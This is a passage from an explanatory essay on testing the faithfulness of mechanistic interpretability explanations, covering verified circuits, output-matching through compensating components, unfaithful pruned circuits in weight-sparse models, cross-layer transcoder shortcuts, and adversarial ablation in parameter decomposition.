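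A proof can rule out failures worse than any found by sampling. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a program called a verifier to try to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the original network's output for every input in a small region around a given image. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in 19.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Circuits found with the verifier met it every time and were only slightly larger.

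Finding a circuit with this guarantee took about 50 minutes instead of 0.23 seconds on CIFAR-10, and about 10 minutes instead of 0.31 seconds on MNIST. Both tests used small vision networks, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. The proof also covers only inputs close to the chosen images, so a rare kind of image that no one selected could still cause a failure.

Other researchers look for the worst ablation instead of the worst input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter on any one input. During training, an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unneeded pieces to remove to do the most damage. This is a much harder test than removing pieces at random, but averaging the damage over inputs would still dilute a failure on rare inputs.

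### Reporting by group

Averaging separately over different kinds of input reduces dilution without making the result depend on a single case. Examples are the split between right and wrong answers and a split by word order. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as in the sentence about John and Mary, than when it came second.

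Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a task in which a prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must say what a given box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's logit difference on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. If 1% of the questions were about the eighth object and the rest about the first, the average score would still be 92%.

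Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other, allowing for sampling noise. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did.

Reporting by group needs more data. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* needed 26,000 prompts to get 225 errors. It left out two other tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test prompts. With seven errors, one error changes error agreement by 14 percentage points. Splitting by errors also requires knowing the right answers.

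Researchers must also know which groups to compare. Someone who assumes that the object in an IOI prompt is irrelevant has no reason to split the prompts by object. Rai and colleagues find groups without labels. They estimate how much each edge contributes to the model's answer on each prompt, cluster the prompts with similar patterns, and look for a separate circuit in each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and check whether each circuit works better on its own cluster than on the others.

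## Matching outputs with the wrong mechanism

An altered model can match the original's output distribution on every input, with an average KL divergence of zero, even if the explanation leaves out parts of the network that matter. This can happen when the omitted parts compensate for one another. Comparing outputs on each input reveals cancellation between inputs, which arises from averaging, but it doesn't reveal this compensation, which happens inside the network before it produces an output.

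### Three sine waves

One of causal scrubbing's developers gave a simple example in reply to the commenter who wanted to compare outputs instead of losses. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three components, A, B and C:

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

The total is sin(x), so a researcher could claim that A does all the work and that B and C make no difference. Setting both B and C to zero seems to confirm this, but setting only one of them to zero does not. The table gives averages over a full cycle:

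| Components set to zero | Output | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | sin(x) | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 |
| C only | 2 sin(x) | 0.5 |

If the researcher only removes B and C together, they cannot tell from any measure of the outputs that the explanation omits two working parts. The same test would equally support the claim that B alone produces the outputs.

If B and C always cancel, leaving them out is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict f(x) on similar inputs. It is less reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. If C stopped responding at large values of x, the output there would double, and someone relying on an explanation based on A alone would not expect it.

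Resampling does not always solve the problem. When several supposedly unimportant activations feed into the same component, Redwood Research by default takes them all from the same random input. If that input is x′, the output is sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x′), which is still sin(x). If B and C instead come from two different random inputs, their contributions no longer cancel, and the average squared change in the output is 1.

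Redwood Research regards both as reasonable experiments that test subtly different hypotheses. Drawing every activation separately is stricter, but it also destroys correlations between activations that the network may need to work normally.

### Circuits from a search for low loss

A search can find exact compensation in a real network because a large network offers so many combinations of nodes to remove. Suppose 10 nodes each add 1 to an output and another 10 each subtract 1. Of the roughly 1.05 million ways to choose which nodes to remove, about 18% remove equal numbers of each kind and leave the output unchanged, although removing any single node would change it.

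In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues used a search of this general kind. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task.

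The search gives each node an on–off switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the size of the circuit. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At a given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

The search selects for low loss on the task rather than for outputs that match the original model's. The researchers also removed only the circuit's nodes from the intact model, and its performance fell sharply. The model therefore depends on those nodes, but they could still function differently in the circuit than in the full model.

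*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes several cases where this seems to happen. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them in much the same way, but replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of means because zeros usually gave smaller circuits.

One task was to complete prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". A circuit of around 10 nodes could do this with low loss. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" for prompts with a male name and "when" for prompts with a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05.

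Some circuits for sensible tasks worked differently from the original model. For example, an attention head involved in choosing the pronoun attends strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every word in the pruned version. The pruned circuit still works because the nodes the head reads from respond strongly only to names.

Individual nodes also behaved differently in a circuit than in the original model. In one circuit, a node responded to the gender of the first name and made "him" less likely when that name was female. In the original model, its activation at the end of the prompt did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.

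In another experiment, the model had to complete prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. The prompts used for pruning always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model scored 81% on prompts where both names had the same gender and 89% on the others, so it did not rely on that rule.

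Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of them followed the wrong rule, giving the right pronoun almost no probability when the two names had the same gender.

### What a comparison with the original model would catch

Drori did not measure KL, but we can infer from the results which failures it would probably have exposed.

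Average KL divergence should easily expose the nonsense circuit, even on the prompts used for pruning. The original model presumably predicts a pronoun. If it gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives them at most 0.05, the KL divergence is at least about 2.4 nats. The difference in loss would also be large, because the original model would be very bad at predicting nonsense. The search did not reveal the problem because it used only the circuit's own loss.

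The wrong pronoun rule is harder to catch because it gives the same answers as the right rule on prompts with two names of opposite genders, so KL could be small on those prompts. KL would be large on prompts with two names of the same gender. For example, if the original model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 and the circuit gives it 0.01, the divergence is 3.25 nats. The difference in loss would also reveal the problem on same-gender prompts, so the choice of prompts matters more here than the choice of measure.

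The changes in attention and in the roles of nodes can leave the outputs on the pruning prompts unchanged. Other prompts might reveal the changes, but a researcher would have to find those prompts. For example, if a prompt contains two names, a head that attends equally to every word would mix information from both, whereas the original head might pick out one. Comparing each node's activations in the circuit and in the original model on the same inputs, as Drori did, is more direct.

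Changing the search to minimize KL would rule out circuits that produce nonsense, but not necessarily those with the wrong mechanism. If a search can find nodes that produce arbitrary words, it may also find nodes that reproduce the model's outputs through a mechanism the model doesn't use. But it would have less freedom, because it would have to match a full distribution on every prompt. The nonsense circuit also needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, which suggests that the network's actual workings constrain the search.

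Some circuits have passed a harder test than achieving low loss. Gao and colleagues found that one model's circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something about how the unpruned model works, because the prediction was about that model's behavior on new inputs.

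Drori's results may also overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. Drori sees the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training models with sparse weights.

### Transcoders that skip a step

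A researcher can also get the right outputs from the wrong mechanism by replacing parts of a network with a simpler substitute. One such substitute is a transcoder, a small network that learns to predict the output of one of a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few of its features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features lead to a model's answer.

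Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested one on a network whose workings they had set by hand. It has four inputs, each either −1 or +1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

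The second layer combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal instead, only e is 1, so i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and four others detected cases in which one of the pairs matched. These features produced the second layer's output directly, whereas the original network cannot produce the answer when the second layer's neuron is switched off.

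The training objective favors this shortcut. It penalizes active features, but an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas using a separate feature for each layer would give a total penalty of 4. A transcoder can therefore lower its penalty by using a sum of early-layer features in place of a multi-step calculation.

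No output measure can detect the shortcut on the 16 possible inputs. A commenter suggested testing values other than −1 and +1, which might expose it. For example, if a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives i = 2, and there is no reason to expect the lookup table to give the same result.

The commenter cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange replied that two mechanisms could agree even on new inputs. For example, one model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both could always be right. The difference would not matter for predicting outputs, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a model calculates an answer or recalls it, which is one of the uses Lange and colleagues have in mind.

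### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues also found signs of the shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, according to the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the model's top answer came from the first two layers, whereas ordinary transcoders spread it across the network.

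Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different explanations. When Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a common software licence with "sell", ordinary transcoders show general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with features specific to the licence. Suppressing the general features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder showed no counterpart to the general features, which suggested that the model had simply memorized the text.

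The intervention shows that the general features can affect the answer, but no one knows the true mechanism. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could be right and that the ordinary transcoders could have invented intermediate steps. They propose penalizing the contribution to each layer separately, so that features no longer get a reduced penalty for writing to many layers. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

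Output comparisons do reveal a problem when cross-layer transcoders replace all of a language model's MLP layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the altered model's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from a large collection of text.

Researchers who trace how a model answers a particular prompt often use a version of the model with the transcoder that adds back the transcoder's errors and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the added errors make up for what the transcoder misses, so the outputs match exactly on that prompt. KL is then zero regardless of how good the transcoder's account is.

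Even matching the output of every layer does not guarantee the right mechanism. An article in the interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread uses a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the extreme case where x is always −2 or 2 in the training data, a transcoder could match the layer's output perfectly by always returning 2.

### Removing parts in every combination

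A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition, the study of how to split a network's weights into meaningful pieces. When many nodes are removed at once, a search for nodes to remove can choose important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter's remedy is to remove only some of the supposedly unneeded nodes, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible, so that an explanation cannot pass because of one favourable combination.

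Parameter decomposition methods have moved in this direction. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) keeps the pieces that seem most important for an input and trains them to reproduce the original output without the rest. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removes random amounts of the unneeded pieces instead. The more recent method by Bushnaq and colleagues also has an adversary choose the most damaging amounts.

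In the last two methods, a separately trained function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The altered model then multiplies the piece by:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random or set by the adversary. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces and their importances so that the KL divergence from the original model stays small as the strengths vary in this way.

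In the three-sine example, suppose the researcher gives A an importance of 1 and B and C an importance of 0. If B and C have strengths b and c, the output is (1 + b − c) sin(x), and the average squared change is (b − c)²/2. Removing both B and C sets b and c to 0, so the change is 0. Choosing b and c independently at random gives an average change of 0.083, and an adversary can raise it to 0.5 by removing only one component. The change is zero for every permitted combination only if B and C also have an importance of 1, so the explanation has to include all three.

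This requirement also rules out a kind of lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate invented piece for each input. Each piece reproduces the right output for its input when all the others are removed, so a test that removed them all together would make this useless decomposition look perfect. But if some of the other pieces stayed active, they would usually interfere with the output.

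Random removal can miss the worst combinations when there are many pieces. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each add 1 to an output and another 100 each subtract 1. Switching each piece on or off at random typically changes the total by about 7, but an adversary can change it by 100 by switching off only the pieces that add. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without an adversary, an adversary could later find combinations that did much more damage than random ones.

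### Limits on the adversary

An adversary with complete freedom could exploit harmless noise to make a good explanation fail, so Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same values of r for every input in a batch.

They justify this limit by considering how people might use the results. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one set of pieces and then run the edited model on all kinds of text. Removing that set might amplify the noise on one unrelated input, but probably not on many. If the decomposition had a systematic flaw, a single edit could cause damage across many inputs, and the restricted adversary could still find that edit. The false claim about the three sine waves would still fail under this limit, because removing B alone changes the output on almost every input.

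The results also depend on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random removal looked fairly harmless, raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. The adversary did far more damage:

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
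| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 320 steps, the altered model's predictions have almost nothing in common with the original's, even though the adversary has changed only pieces that are supposed to be at least partly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they do not know how robust it should be. They suggest considering which pieces people would realistically remove, and on which inputs, because a rare combination that no one would use might not matter.

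Ablation can also put a network into states it would never normally reach. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such unnatural activations with three common ways of altering a network. For example, suppose all of a network's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

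A difference between altered and natural activations is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. Such a pathway may produce exactly the output that a false hypothesis predicts. An adversary might also make a good explanation look bad by causing damage through such pathways. Grant and colleagues reduced the risk by adding a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty made the activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the intervention.
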